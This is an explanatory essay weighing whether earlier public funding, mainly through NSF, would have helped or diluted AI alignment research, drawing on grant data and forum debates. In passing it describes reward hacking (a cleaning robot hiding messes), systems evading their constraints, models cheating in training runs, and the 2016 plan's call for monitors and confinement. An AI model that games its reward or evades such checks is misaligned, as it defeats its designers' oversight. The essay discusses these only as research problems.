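# Would earlier government funding have helped or diluted AI alignment research?

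## What the question asks and where public funding stood before 2023

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their makers intend. Until 2023, private donors and a few companies paid for most of it. Governments spent billions on science, and a fair amount on AI, but set aside almost nothing specifically for alignment. Public agencies have since begun to fund it, and people who care about the problem disagree about what earlier public funding would have done. Some believe it would have brought researchers, rigour and respectability to a very small field. Others believe it would have pulled the field towards problems that are easier to fund, and still others doubt it would have changed much.

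### Alignment, robustness and fairness

A cleaning robot is a common illustration of an alignment failure. If its designers reward it whenever its camera sees no mess, the robot may learn to cover messes up, which earns the same reward as cleaning. It has not malfunctioned, but the goal its designers wrote down differs from the one they had in mind. Alex Kozak of X, the laboratory once known as Google X, cited messes and cover-ups when the White House asked for comments on AI in 2016. His reply appears in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit and one of the oldest alignment organisations. In the same consultation, Andrew Critch of MIRI explained that very capable systems need special care because a powerful enough system may find "clever" ways around its constraints, so designers have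 to look for the loopholes themselves.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when inputs are unusual or have been deliberately altered. A face recognition system that identifies a man correctly until he puts on a false nose is not robust. Its designers specified the right goal, but the system falls short of it. Fairness research deals with a different problem. If a bank trains a system on its past lending decisions, and its loan officers used to turn down women whose finances matched those of men they approved, the system will probably learn to do the same. Robustness and fairness research both belong to near-term safety work, which studies failures of systems already in use.

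The boundaries between these problems are unclear. Methods for looking inside a model, for instance, help with all of them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), which tried to sort papers by subject, found the line between frontier safety and its neighbours "inherently fuzzy". There is also disagreement about whether work on current systems will transfer to the alignment of far more advanced ones. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, defended the hypothesis that at least some of it will. Anyone who rejects that hypothesis will see a robustness grant as funding for a different subject.

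### How a public grant works

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main public funder of American academic computer science. NSF's *Merit Review Process Fiscal Year 2021 Digest* (2023) reports that the agency spends more than $8.5 billion a year across the sciences, and that in fiscal 2021 it made 11,344 new awards and funded 26% of proposals.

A grant usually begins with a funding call, a public invitation for proposals that states what is in and out of scope. The idea for a call can come from the priorities of the agency or the administration, or from papers and workshops, according to *From Application to Award* (2023), a guide from UIDP, an association that promotes research links between universities and companies. The agency then considers partners, which can include companies and nonprofits, before it finalizes the text.

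Outsiders can try to influence this stage. In January 2022 a group posted *Action* on the Effective Altruism Forum to recruit people to urge NSF to make AI safety a 2023 topic in its Convergence Accelerator programme. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many early alignment donors came from it.) Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose own research had benefited, reported that a similar coordinated response had earlier led NSF to pick disinformation as a 2021 topic, with $9 million in funding.

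Once the call is out, applicants have at least 90 days to write. At NSF, each proposal then goes to a programme officer, who picks reviewers and recommends awards. Until December 2025, the officer normally needed at least three outside experts; NSF then cut the minimum to two (McKenzie 2026, *FYI science policy briefs*). The reviewers judge the quality of the research ("intellectual merit") and its likely effect on society ("broader impacts"). In fiscal 2022, NSF gathered 187,000 reviews of 39,000 proposals.

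The reviews do not bind the officer, who also weighs factors such as the balance of approaches and the need to build capacity in a new area. A proposal with mixed reviews can therefore win funding over one that every reviewer rated highly. The agency aims to answer within six months, and did so for 78% of proposals in fiscal 2012, according to NSF (2013). A division director signs off on the officer's recommendation, and the award usually follows within 30 days.

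Under NSF's official timeline, about ten months pass between a call for proposals and an award. Grantees must then hire students, and a doctorate takes perhaps five more years. A call in early 2016 could have produced its first new PhDs around 2022. A call in early 2020 would have produced hardly any before 2023, though it could have funded established researchers sooner.

### The plans of 2016 and 2019

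In October 2016 the US government published two documents that touched on alignment. One, a White House report on the future of AI, concluded that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" (a passage MIRI reproduced), but it also recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

The other document was NITRD's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, from the federal programme that coordinates computing research. It has seven strategies, and the fourth is about safety and security. Goal misspecification, the cleaning robot's problem, appears there in a list of challenges. The strategy ends with a paragraph under the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which is two sentences long. The first raises the possibility of software that rewrites and improves itself. The second lists four things to develop:

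- monitors that check a system's behaviour against its designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system during evaluation
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- value frameworks that provably resist self-modification

That is a recognisable alignment agenda, if a short one. The paragraph names no budget, agency or date.

The federal committee that updated the plan in 2019 kept the paragraph word for word. Its additions on safety covered inputs that trick a model, poisoned training data, and attacks that make a model reveal private information. Under the safety heading, it also listed what agencies had started since 2016. The research programmes on that list were all about defending AI systems against attack, and none addressed value alignment. Even so, in 2022 a commenter on *Action* found the 2019 wording heartening, though they were unsure it would lead to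 anything.

No dedicated call for proposals followed either plan, though agencies did fund research on explanation, robustness and fairness in these years. NSF launched its first safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), in 2023. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest private funder of AI safety research.

Some respondents to the 2016 consultation had asked for more public funding. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wrote that it could help researchers tackle alignment early. Stephen Smith, who replied for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) submitted four "shovel ready" topics: oversight of systems that get little human feedback, AI that does not resist interruption,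 prevention of reward hacking (as in the cleaning robot example) and value learning.

### How much money there was

The most detailed early count is Seb Farquhar's, in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at FHI and MIRI, then $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, but Leech quotes a later total of $9.09 million.

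These figures are rough. They include strategy and outreach, so technical alignment research received less than the totals. The figure for company spending is a guess based on $300,000 per researcher. Even private grants took time to fund work. Farquhar assumed that recipients of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, the first large private round, spent none of the money that year and only 37% of it in 2016. The sums were larger by the end of the decade. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million in 2020.

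Public spending is harder to estimate because the figure depends almost entirely on what counts as alignment research. Governments had set aside almost no money for alignment by name. Some researchers worked on it under ordinary academic grants, and a fair central guess for that funding is $1 million a year, though anything from about $0.2 million to more than $60 million is defensible. Using a broader definition that includes fairness and explainability, *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, an observatory that tracks scientific publications, counted about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022, or about 2% of all AI research.

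Leech tried to connect the narrow count to the broad one with a formula for the share of academic AI work that is relevant to alignment:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI research aimed at capabilities, and S is the share aimed at short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and assumed their relevant work was 80% less effective per unit than explicit alignment work. If SR were 1% of 90,000 people, those 900 researchers would count as 180 after the discount, compared with roughly 110 in a 2019 review of the explicit field.

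But the whole estimate is multiplied by SL, so if near-term and long-term safety are really separate problems, SL is close to zero and so is the academic contribution. A commenter objected that alignment "probably requires really focused attention", and credited the explicit field with about 70% of the value produced. Leech had little confidence in the particular numbers, so they don't support a dollar figure. The narrow count is the better baseline for a question about earlier alignment funding, since nobody disputes that governments paid for robustness and fairness. On that count, private funding was many times larger than public funding.

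### When, how much and by what route

"Earlier government funding" could mean a call for proposals in 2016, when the plan first named value alignment, or one in 2020, when the abilities of large language models were becoming clear. The field's size differed greatly between those years. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows, and AI Impacts estimates that there were three or four full-time safety researchers at Google DeepMind and perhaps one or two at OpenAI and Google Brain.

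The amount of funding matters at least as much. Ten million dollars a year would have been about 0.1% of NSF's 2021 budget, but more than the whole field spent in 2016. At $300,000 per researcher, it would have paid for 33 people, over twice the number at those four organisations. In 2020 it would have equalled between a fifth and all of Ord's estimate. A commenter on *Action* doubted that NSF could be persuaded to spend 2% of its budget, or $170 million. A billion dollars a year would have been about 150 times the field's 2016 spending, and most of the recipients would have had to enter the field because of the money.

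The question also depends on how the money is distributed. In an open, peer-reviewed call, academics from established fields do much of the judging. A programme run by a specialist, as at DARPA, the US military's research agency, gives one manager far more say over goals and teams. On a smaller scale, NSF staff can approve grants for early exploratory work without outside review. A government institute can hire its own researchers and decide what to study; the main example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Someone could, without contradiction, support a $10 million specialist programme in 2016 and oppose a billion-dollar open call that year.

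### Three forms of dilution

Dilution happens when a field loses focus as funding supports more work that does not address its core problem. The word comes up in the discussion of *Action*, where one commenter feared that NSF money would go to "existing academics in related fields who are able to reframe their research" as safety.

That commenter described relabelling, in which researchers present work they would have done anyway in the words of a new funding call. For example, a group that studies how noise affects image classifiers writes "alignment" into its next proposal and carries on as before. The funder loses money, and readers have a harder time finding the papers that matter, but the people already working on alignment can ignore the relabelled work.

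Displacement means that the field loses researchers to other topics that have funding. For example, someone working on how humans could supervise a system more capable than themselves switches to research on noisy images because grants are available for it.

Capture of standards happens when newcomers start to decide what counts as good work, through peer review, hiring and grant panels. The researcher on supervision may then want to stay but find that journals reject her papers and departments will not hire her. Capture could outlast the grants that started it. Relabelling can go on for years without either of the other two, as long as the people working on the core problem have another source of income.

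### Evidence about a history that did not happen

All the evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe how alignment research would have developed with a different budget in 2016. Economists have studied targeted funding in other sciences by comparing researchers or fields that received it with similar ones that did not. These comparisons can show whether money moves scientists to new topics and how much it takes, but not whether alignment would have behaved like an established field with laboratories and agreed methods.

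The public AI programmes of the same years are a closer comparison because they involved the same agencies and many of the researchers who would have applied for alignment grants. Their results help show what those institutions could do, though the agencies were asking for work other than alignment. Grantees and programme officers can describe pressures that publication counts miss, but people who volunteer a story about a grant tend to have had a strong reaction to it.

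Any estimate must also account for how private funders would have responded. A public grant for a project that donors would otherwise have supported adds nothing unless the donors spend their own money on something else useful.

The most direct evidence comes from funding calls since 2023 that named safety or alignment, because they show who applies and who wins. But these calls came after ChatGPT had made AI famous, when the field had more people and better methods, so good results may lead us to overestimate what a call in 2016 would have achieved. Researchers also have more reason to relabel their work when a subject is fashionable, which could lead us to underestimate it.

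## The case that earlier public money would have helped

Supporters of earlier public funding made their most concrete attempt to get it in January 2022, when a small group tried to persuade NSF to adopt AI safety as a research topic. They wanted the money, but they also expected a public programme to make the subject respectable and attract researchers who would stay after the grants ran out.

### The 2022 bid for an NSF topic

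The group targeted the Convergence Accelerator, a programme in which NSF picks a few topics each year and pays mixed teams from universities, companies and nonprofits to work on them. NSF (2021) had invited topic ideas on 13 December. Replying took little effort, since a reply only had to explain which social need the topic would serve, who would have to take part, and what a team could deliver in three years. Staff would then talk to up to 12 respondents, pay for workshops on the promising ideas, and use the findings to choose the 2023 topics.

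Shiri Dori-Hacohen described the opportunity in an email to an AI safety list run by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. Evan R. Murphy published an excerpt in *Action* on 20 January, less than six weeks before the deadline, and asked readers to sign up for a few quick, coordinated steps. Dori-Hacohen wanted several people to submit distinct but related proposals, because she believed disinformation researchers had won their topic for 2021 that way.

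The $9 million she cited for that topic matches the grant figures. NSF gave $21 million to 28 teams in the 2021 round, an average of $750,000 each, and 12 of the teams were working on trust and authenticity in communications. It is harder to say whether the coordinated replies caused NSF to choose the topic. Dori-Hacohen was one of the grantees and may well have known why it was chosen, but NSF also described the topic as complementing wider federal efforts against misinformation, so it could have been popular in Washington even without the replies.

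She thought the bid could be worthwhile even if it failed. If it succeeded, more researchers would hear about AI safety because of the money, and some would move into it. If it failed, the programme managers would still have read the replies. She wrote that the managers have "incredible influence on the field", so even a slight shift in their opinion could help later. On money alone, a 5% chance of another $9 million would be worth $450,000, which would easily justify answering a few questionnaires.

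Some readers feared that the money would dilute the field. To avoid this, one participant suggested asking NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a neural network compute. Such concrete work might drift less than theory would.

The idea of an AI safety topic got quite far. NSF paid for workshops on eleven ideas, including provably safe and beneficial AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, hosted that workshop in October 2022 on a grant of $93,856, according to NSF. It isn't clear whether Murphy's volunteers were involved. Louiqa Raschid of the University of Maryland led another of the workshops, on the ethical design of AI. Its participants concentrated on near-future uses and, in *C-Accel Track Recommendation*, asked for their own 2023 topic. NSF was to use the two workshops' reports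 to decide whether to go ahead with a programme worth up to $40 million over three years, according to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*.

In the end NSF chose equitable access to water, chemical sensors, and designs inspired by biology.

The remaining argument is Dori-Hacohen's, about programme managers. In 2023 NSF announced a $20 million call for safety research, though through a different programme. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the call followed a year of negotiation and would not have happened without Open Philanthropy's contribution. The talks therefore began at about the time of Murphy's post. The campaign may have made NSF staff more willing to listen, but Open Philanthropy's offer to share the cost is a simpler explanation.

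### Legitimacy

Academics treat a public grant differently from a donation. Suppose the NSF names alignment in a call for proposals and a young professor wins an award. Outside experts have rated her proposal, so a tenure committee that knows nothing about alignment can rely on their judgement. With tenure, she can take on students and sit on grant panels herself. Officials can also more easily defend choosing an adviser who has federal funding.

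NSF hoped for something like this in 2023, when it called its commitment to safety research "a clear message to the AI research community". Even the commenter on *Action* who worried most about relabelled work agreed that NSF money could significantly raise the field's prestige.

The subject lacked that kind of standing. Francesca Rossi, then president of the main international AI conference body, received one of the Future of Life Institute's private grants in 2015. She said in the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* that the programme filled a gap in international funding. Seven years later, the NSF record for the Berkeley workshop still described the topic as one that engineering and computing researchers had "very sparsely visited".

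But earlier public grants would have made much difference only if the lack of them was keeping people out, and CHAI's experience counts against this. The centre ran on donations, yet its students found good jobs. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists four who finished doctorates between May 2022 and April 2023. One became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, another became a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, and the other two went to DeepMind and to FAR.ai, a new company for safety research.

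CHAI, however, had Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, to vouch for it. A federal award would have been more useful to a junior professor in a less famous department, but only if the grant panel rewarded alignment in particular. If the call said "safety" and the panel chose projects on noisy images, her colleagues would have learned to respect that work rather than alignment research.

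### Doctoral students

Much of a typical computer science grant pays for doctoral students, so a public programme could have trained people as well as paid for research. How soon it could have done so depends on when the money arrived. The dates below assume about ten months from call to award and an autumn start for new students.

| Funding | Students start | Finish in five years | Finish in six years |
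|---|---|---|---|
| Grants already in hand by autumn 2016 | 2016 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Call in early 2016 | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Call in early 2017 | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Call in early 2020 | 2021 | 2026 | 2027 |

The third row shows the realistic timeline if NSF had acted on the federal plan of October 2016. The first new doctorates would have come after the release of ChatGPT. CHAI's history provides a rough check on these dates. It opened in 2016 (CHAI, 2022), and the four graduates Russell lists finished six or seven years later.

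Some benefits would have come sooner. A professor with a new award can move a second-year student onto it immediately, so a call for proposals in early 2016 would have produced its first doctorates by about 2020. Students also publish before they graduate, and CHAI's student researchers produced 32 papers in the year Russell covers.

Public money could have trained many researchers relative to the size of the field. If a student costs $100,000 a year including tuition and overheads, $10 million a year would support 100 students, more than the number of full-time safety researchers at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain combined at the end of 2016. About 20 of those students would finish each year.

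The best evidence that enough good applicants would have come forward is the private grant round of 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) reports about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. The institute chose 37 teams, a success rate of 12%, which is less than half of NSF's in 2021, and planned to give them about $7 million. But people ask for money for all sorts of things, and the winning projects included studies of economics and of autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy's assessment is more useful evidence. It helped evaluate the proposals, judged that the good ones were worth more than the money available, and recommended a further $1,186,000. Good work was therefore short of money in 2015, whatever one thinks of later claims that the field had plenty, but the shortage may have been closer to $1 million than to the roughly $90 million in requests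 that went unfunded.

Supervision would probably have been the tighter limit. When Gavin Leech estimated academia's contribution to safety in 2020, he listed its supply of senior researchers as an advantage, because the explicit alignment field was short of people who could train juniors. A commenter replied that most safety students in universities had advisers without much insight into long-term alignment. If so, the shortage of suitable advisers was surely worse in 2016. A programme with 20 students could have relied on the few professors who understood the problem, and some of its graduates could have supervised the next group, but a programme that began with 100 would have had to take most of its supervisors from neighbouring subjects.

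### Rigour

Much early alignment work appeared in forum posts and informal papers, and supporters of public funding hoped that academic habits would improve it. Peer review alone is a weak reason to want government money, because the private grant round of 2015 was already peer-reviewed. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* claims to be the first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety. A large public funder could more easily have paid for second laboratories to repeat experiments and for researchers from older disciplines to join the field.

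Statistical expertise is one example of what the field stood to gain. Suppose a team trains a model 20 times in the usual way and sees it cheat in four runs, then trains it 20 times with a new method and sees it cheat in one. Even if the new method had no effect, chance would split the five bad runs at least that unevenly about a third of the time. A statistician would ask for more runs before anyone built on the apparent improvement.

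Control theory lets an engineer define a set of safe states, such as every position in which a drone is clear of the ceiling, and prove that the controller will never take the drone outside it. Engineers can similarly use formal verification to prove that a program meets a written specification.

Researchers from these disciplines were willing to talk to alignment researchers when someone paid for a meeting. The Berkeley workshop brought together 51 people from fields including control theory, formal methods, statistics, safety engineering, philosophy and law, at a cost of about $1,800 per person. Russell describes it as CHAI's first government-funded workshop. NSF held another workshop in 2022 and invited specialists in formal methods and programming languages. CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* announced it on a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems.

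Proofs are hard to apply because someone has to write down what the system should do. A commenter on Leech's essay pointed out that nobody has a formal specification for recognising kittens, let alone for "doesn't manipulate us". *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an NSF workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, acknowledges that verification is hard to scale up and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Participants in Raschid's workshop thought the field lacked a clear measure even of safe driving.

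Earlier contact would therefore have helped unevenly. Better statistics would have been useful once alignment researchers were running experiments, but in 2016 much of their work was still theory, with little to replicate. Proofs could have helped with the core problem only after someone had expressed "what the designers intended" in mathematics, which is a large part of the alignment problem itself.

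### A second source of money

A field that depends on a few donors can suddenly lose much of its income. Early in 2022, the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which soon became one of the larger funders of work on AI risk. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some people who had already received money worried that they would have to return it.

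An NSF award already under way that month would have continued, but nobody could have obtained a new one in time to meet the next month's payroll. Existing awards would have protected mostly university groups. They would have missed many of those who were hit, because the Future Fund had supported individuals and very young organisations, which rarely hold NSF grants.

The general argument is about diversification. If two funders each have a 10% chance of failing over some period, and their failures are independent, a field that relies on both has a 1% chance of losing everything. (It also has a 19% chance of losing at least one of them, so its life is not exactly calm.)

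Public funders do fail in this sense. In April 2025 NSF cancelled grants for research on misinformation, including one held by Dori-Hacohen, who had held up the subject as a model three years earlier. The newsletter Indicator confirmed at least 25 cancellations, worth $24.5 million. Researchers stood to lose the roughly $7.5 million they had not yet spent. Zimmer and Miller (2025) counted more than 400 cancelled NSF awards in all. One of them paid for Casey Fiesler's work on teaching people about AI, and Fiesler suspected that she lost the grant because its summary contained the word "misinformation".

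The NSF grant cancellations weaken the case for public money as a safe source of funding, but they do less to weaken the case for having two sources. FTX collapsed because of fraud, and NSF cancelled grants because a new administration objected to their subject, so neither event made the other more likely. The case for two sources also requires each to be large enough to keep a research group going when the other disappears, and before 2023 public money was far too small for that.

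### Why companies might not pay

*Science of Safe AI* argues more generally for public funding. The participants reasoned that the AI industry gives safety lower priority because it is hard to make money from, and that this makes it a particularly good subject for academics with government grants.

Companies underfund safety research when most of the benefit goes to others, which economists would call a market failure. A safety result might cost $5 million to produce and be worth $2 million to the company that finds it, plus another $20 million to rival companies, their customers and everyone else, who can all read the paper for free. The company will not pay for the research, although society would gain a net $17 million from it. A government can pay because it acts for everybody who benefits.

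Companies have a commercial reason to solve some alignment problems without public money. Leech gives the example, borrowed from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, of a cleaning robot that may throw away dusty valuables or tear open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so its maker has a strong reason to work out how to give it better goals. The case for public money is stronger for failures that customers don't see. If a model behaves well in every situation its users can check, and would behave badly only once it was much more capable, fixing it adds little to this year's sales.

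An agency that wanted to correct the market failure in 2016 would have had to pick out the problems that companies were likely to neglect. Private donors were already doing this, but governments could have done it on a larger scale, and they have some obligation to pay for things that benefit everyone.

### What academics were already contributing

Leech's estimate suggests that universities were producing useful work before anyone paid them to aim at alignment. If 1% of academic AI work was relevant, the 900 people doing it were equivalent to 180 alignment researchers after the 80% discount, compared with about 110 people working explicitly on alignment. The two groups would be equal if about 0.6% of academic AI work was relevant.

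The estimate was conservative in some ways. Leech excluded companies and every discipline except computer science, and counted university centres such as CHAI as part of the explicit field. The estimate also left out academia's influence on policy and its ability to train people. As a check, Leech looked for academic contributions and found nine from about two decades. But Leech named two ideas from the explicit field in 2019 alone that seemed more significant than any of the nine, and a commenter thought this was inconsistent with the headcount.

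The 80% discount is the weakest part of Leech's estimate. The commenter who credited the explicit field with 70% of the value produced implied a discount of about 95%, if Leech's other numbers are kept. Another was unsure whether working on a relevant topic without alignment in mind would make someone 10% or 98% less useful. Across that range, the 900 relevant academics are equivalent to between 18 and 810 alignment researchers.

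That second commenter concluded that if intent matters so much, getting academics to do the work for the right reasons would bring huge gains. This helps the case for public funding, because a funding call is one way to attempt it. Suppose a call in 2016 had persuaded 50 of those academics to aim directly at alignment, and they had become as productive as people already in the field. Under Leech's discount, each had been worth a fifth of an alignment researcher, so the field would have gained the equivalent of 40 researchers. Under a 98% discount, it would have gained 49. The estimated gain from a call is therefore slightly larger for people who think little of academia's accidental contribution than it is for Leech, as long as the 50 academics change what they are trying to find out and not just how they describe it to NSF.

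## The case that it would have diluted the field

A funding call helps only if the people who answer it change what they work on. Most critics of the 2022 campaign for an NSF safety topic expected applicants to continue their existing work. Some thought public money would do alignment research more harm than good.

### Who would have applied, and who would have judged

The first critic to reply to *Action*, a commenter who writes as Larks, began by considering who would apply for NSF money. At least four large private funders were already paying for safety research. They used judges who knew the subject, kept their forms short and decided quickly, but still struggled to find enough good people to fund. An NSF proposal takes longer to write, and the answer can take more than six months. Larks therefore expected strong safety researchers to apply to private funders, and NSF's money to go mostly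 to academics from neighbouring fields who relabelled their work as safety research.

This argument works only while private money is plentiful, and in 2016 it wasn't. The Future of Life Institute's grant round had just left good proposals unfunded, and the rejected researchers would have welcomed even a slow NSF call. Private money was plentiful in early 2022, but that didn't last. Ten months before FTX collapsed, Murphy warned that the funding could end quickly, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he saw no substantial probability of that over the next few years.

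Larks also worried that reviewers could have excellent qualifications but little understanding of the problem. This would probably have been worse in an earlier programme. If a call in 2016 had attracted 300 proposals, as the Future of Life Institute's round did, NSF would have needed 900 reviews, at three per proposal. MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps 15 full-time safety researchers between them. Each would have had to write 60 reviews to cover them all, and many would have been applicants themselves, so outsiders would have done most of the reviewing. But the private round faced the same shortage, so the difficulty came more from the field's small size than from government involvement.

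Another reader of Murphy's appeal worried that academia would adopt alignment too soon, while its ideas were still poor. Courses and careers would be built on those ideas, making it harder for better ones to gain attention. In the reader's scenario, a small field left alone for one more year finds a better approach, and academics who start from it solve the problem in two fewer years. Going mainstream early would therefore delay the solution by a net year. The reader put the chance of something like this at 6% or more. At 6%, the expected delay is about three weeks, which even a modest programme might make up. The reader still wanted advocates to continue, but with precautions.

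The risk of backing the wrong kind of system was probably higher in 2016 than in 2020. The 2016 federal plan listed value learning and frameworks that provably resist self-modification, and its drafters could not have known that large language models would soon dominate the subject. A student who started on those topics in 2017 would have finished in 2022, when the field was rather different.

### Grants that people regretted

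Habryka thought NSF's involvement would probably be bad for the world. When Murphy pressed him for reasons, he gave a "very very rough outline". He wrote that over the years he had talked to people at several alignment and effective altruist organisations who had accepted money from NSF or other government bodies. He thought all of them had regretted it and had found that it strongly distorted their research.

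Habryka's comment is the closest thing to direct evidence in the 2022 debate, but it is thin, because he did not say how many people he had in mind, what they had worked on or what went wrong. One possible mechanism is that a group promises three years of results, discovers in the first year that it asked the wrong question, and carries on because it has to report progress. But private funders can also demand reports, so this problem is not unique to government funding.

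Habryka's report also has a selection problem, because the people Habryka knew worked in organisations with private donors, which academics content with NSF grants had less reason to join. Dori-Hacohen, who campaigned for more NSF money after receiving some for her work on disinformation, is a partial counterexample. The report is a good reason to ask former grantees what happened to them, but it can't support an estimate of how often grants distort research.

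He also believed that money from agencies like NSF had derailed whole fields, including nanotechnology, and he expected an NSF programme to attract hostile people who would distract and disrupt alignment researchers.

### The median researcher

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on alignment theory, gave a fuller account in 2023 of how public money could derail a field. Someone had asked why so few people were calling for it. Wentworth answered that if he had to choose between public funding and no funding, he would choose none. Another participant asked how the field could possibly make less progress with $100 billion a year. His answer went roughly like this:

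1. Typical researchers, not the best ones, determine which work a field admires and copies. The best psychologists knew enough statistics to recognise a bad study, but the median psychologist did not, so studies that later failed to replicate became famous.
2. A flood of money brings in people whose projects are about alignment in name only. They soon make up more than 90% of the field.
3. The newcomers come to decide whose work gets attention and then whose work gets grants. Their standards have little to do with usefulness, and they defend those standards because their own careers depend on them.
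4. Nothing outside the field corrects them. A badly designed aeroplane crashes, but nobody can yet test whether a method would control a system far more capable than its designers.
5. Politicians cannot judge the research themselves, so they defer to the recognised experts, and by now the newcomers determine who those are.

Useful work would continue, but mainly among people who had figured out the real problem themselves and knew how to trick funders into paying for it.

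A critic asked Wentworth to name one kind of research that public funding would have prevented. Wentworth thought this was the wrong question and answered with a story. A farmer catches a leprechaun, who earns his freedom by pointing out the tree where his gold is buried. The farmer has no shovel, so he ties a ribbon around the trunk and makes the leprechaun promise not to remove it. When the farmer returns with a shovel, the ribbon is still there, but every other tree in the forest has one too.

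Good research may still get done but become hard to find. Wentworth agreed that a little bad research hardly matters. In his view, the harm starts when good researchers have trouble finding one another, when most beginners learn from weak work, and when an official who consults a random expert usually gets bad advice.

The claim about the median depends on who is in the majority, and funding a majority of a tiny field takes little money. Nobody was proposing $100 billion a year, nearly 12 times NSF's budget and about 15,000 times what the field spent in 2016. But an extra $10 million in 2016 would have made publicly funded researchers about 60% of the field, if everyone cost the same. Based on Toby Ord's range for 2020, the same sum would have made them between 17% and 50% that year. So if Wentworth is right about medians, and if most grantees would have done weak work, public money was more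 dangerous early than late, the opposite of what supporters usually assume.

The claim about medians is doubtful. When Wentworth defended it at greater length, some readers replied that heads of laboratories matter more than typical researchers because they decide what their staff do. Others replied that a small minority has most of the influence in any field. One reader noted that average engineers copy the best ones because the best visibly build better things. That reply applies less well to alignment, where results are harder to see.

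Another reader remembered a researcher who had admitted, before psychology's replication crisis, that their work was unreliable, but had carried on because everyone else worked the same way. If that was common, psychologists lacked the incentive to do sound research more than the knowledge of how to do it. This matters for public funding because a programme officer can't easily make the average applicant wiser, but can pay for replications and refuse to judge applicants by how many papers they have published.

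### Do cancer trials support the argument?

Wentworth compared alignment with cancer research, imagining that cancer research starts out much like the rest of medicine until a politician declares war on cancer and greatly increases its funding. Based on a chart of clinical trial results, Wentworth thought it plausible that funders could cut cancer research by a factor of ten and lose almost nothing, because the pass rate for cancer trials would rise to the level of other areas.

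The gap he noticed is real. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) followed drug development programmes from the first human trials to approval, using records from 2000 to 2015 and counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one programme. Among company-sponsored programmes, 3.4% of those for cancer reached approval, compared with 20.9% of all others.

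Much of the gap comes from the way companies test cancer drugs. When Wong and colleagues looked only at each drug's lead indication, the main disease it was meant to treat, the success rate rose to 11.4% for cancer and 23.4% for everything else, which narrowed the gap from sixfold to twofold. There were 17,368 cancer programmes but only 3,107 for lead indications, or between five and six programmes for each lead, compared with fewer than two in other areas. Companies often try the same drug against several cancers, and most of the extra attempts fail, which probably explains why the gap narrowed. Those extra attempts may still be a sensible way to use a drug they have already developed.

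A tenfold cut would also have to spare nearly all the successful programmes. If a tenth as many programmes produced the same number of approvals, the success rate for cancer would be 34%, slightly above that for vaccines, which had the highest rate in the study. Funders could achieve this only if they knew in advance which drugs would fail. If they cut programmes at random, they would lose nine in ten approvals.

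Later figures further weaken the comparison. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, put the success rate for 2014 to 2023 at 4.7% for cancer and 6.7% for all diseases. The method differs from the earlier study's, so these numbers don't show a change over time. The rate was 5.3% for neurology and 4.5% for respiratory medicine, which was lower than the rate for cancer. Chancellor does blame some cancer failures on crowding. Many companies chase the same targets, and only drugs that differ clearly from their rivals have much chance of selling. A company may abandon a drug that works because a competitor arrived first. This is wasteful, but it doesn't mean that researchers have forgotten how to recognise good work. Chancellor also notes that a low success rate can mean that companies are taking more risks on hard diseases.

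All the rates quoted here from Wong and colleagues are for company-sponsored trials, so they provide little evidence about whether government grants lower scientific standards. Wentworth warned that low pass rates don't prove that most cancer research is useless. He accepted that the field had made steady progress, which he explained by the fact that trials eventually show whether a treatment works. The trial data support a general worry about diminishing returns, but not the claim that nine-tenths of the money achieves nothing. Psychology is the better comparison for the loss of standards.

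### Machine learning, French mathematics and private donors

Machine learning was an obvious counterexample. One participant in the 2023 discussion understood it to be a huge, largely publicly funded field that still makes rapid progress, though companies have also paid for much of the research. The participant suggested that it progresses quickly because researchers can test their ideas by experiment and leading conferences reject about three papers in four. Some ideas in alignment can also be tested by experiment. A researcher who claims to have found the part of a model that recognises French can switch that part off and see whether the model still recognises French.

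Murphy had hoped to exploit this by limiting NSF's grants to interpretability. Wentworth accepted that interpretability could provide useful foundations, but he thought that concentrating on it would make the larger problem worse. People can usually fix the dangers they can see and measure. In his view, the dangers that might kill everybody give no clear signal beforehand, and a field that chooses problems that give good feedback will neglect them.

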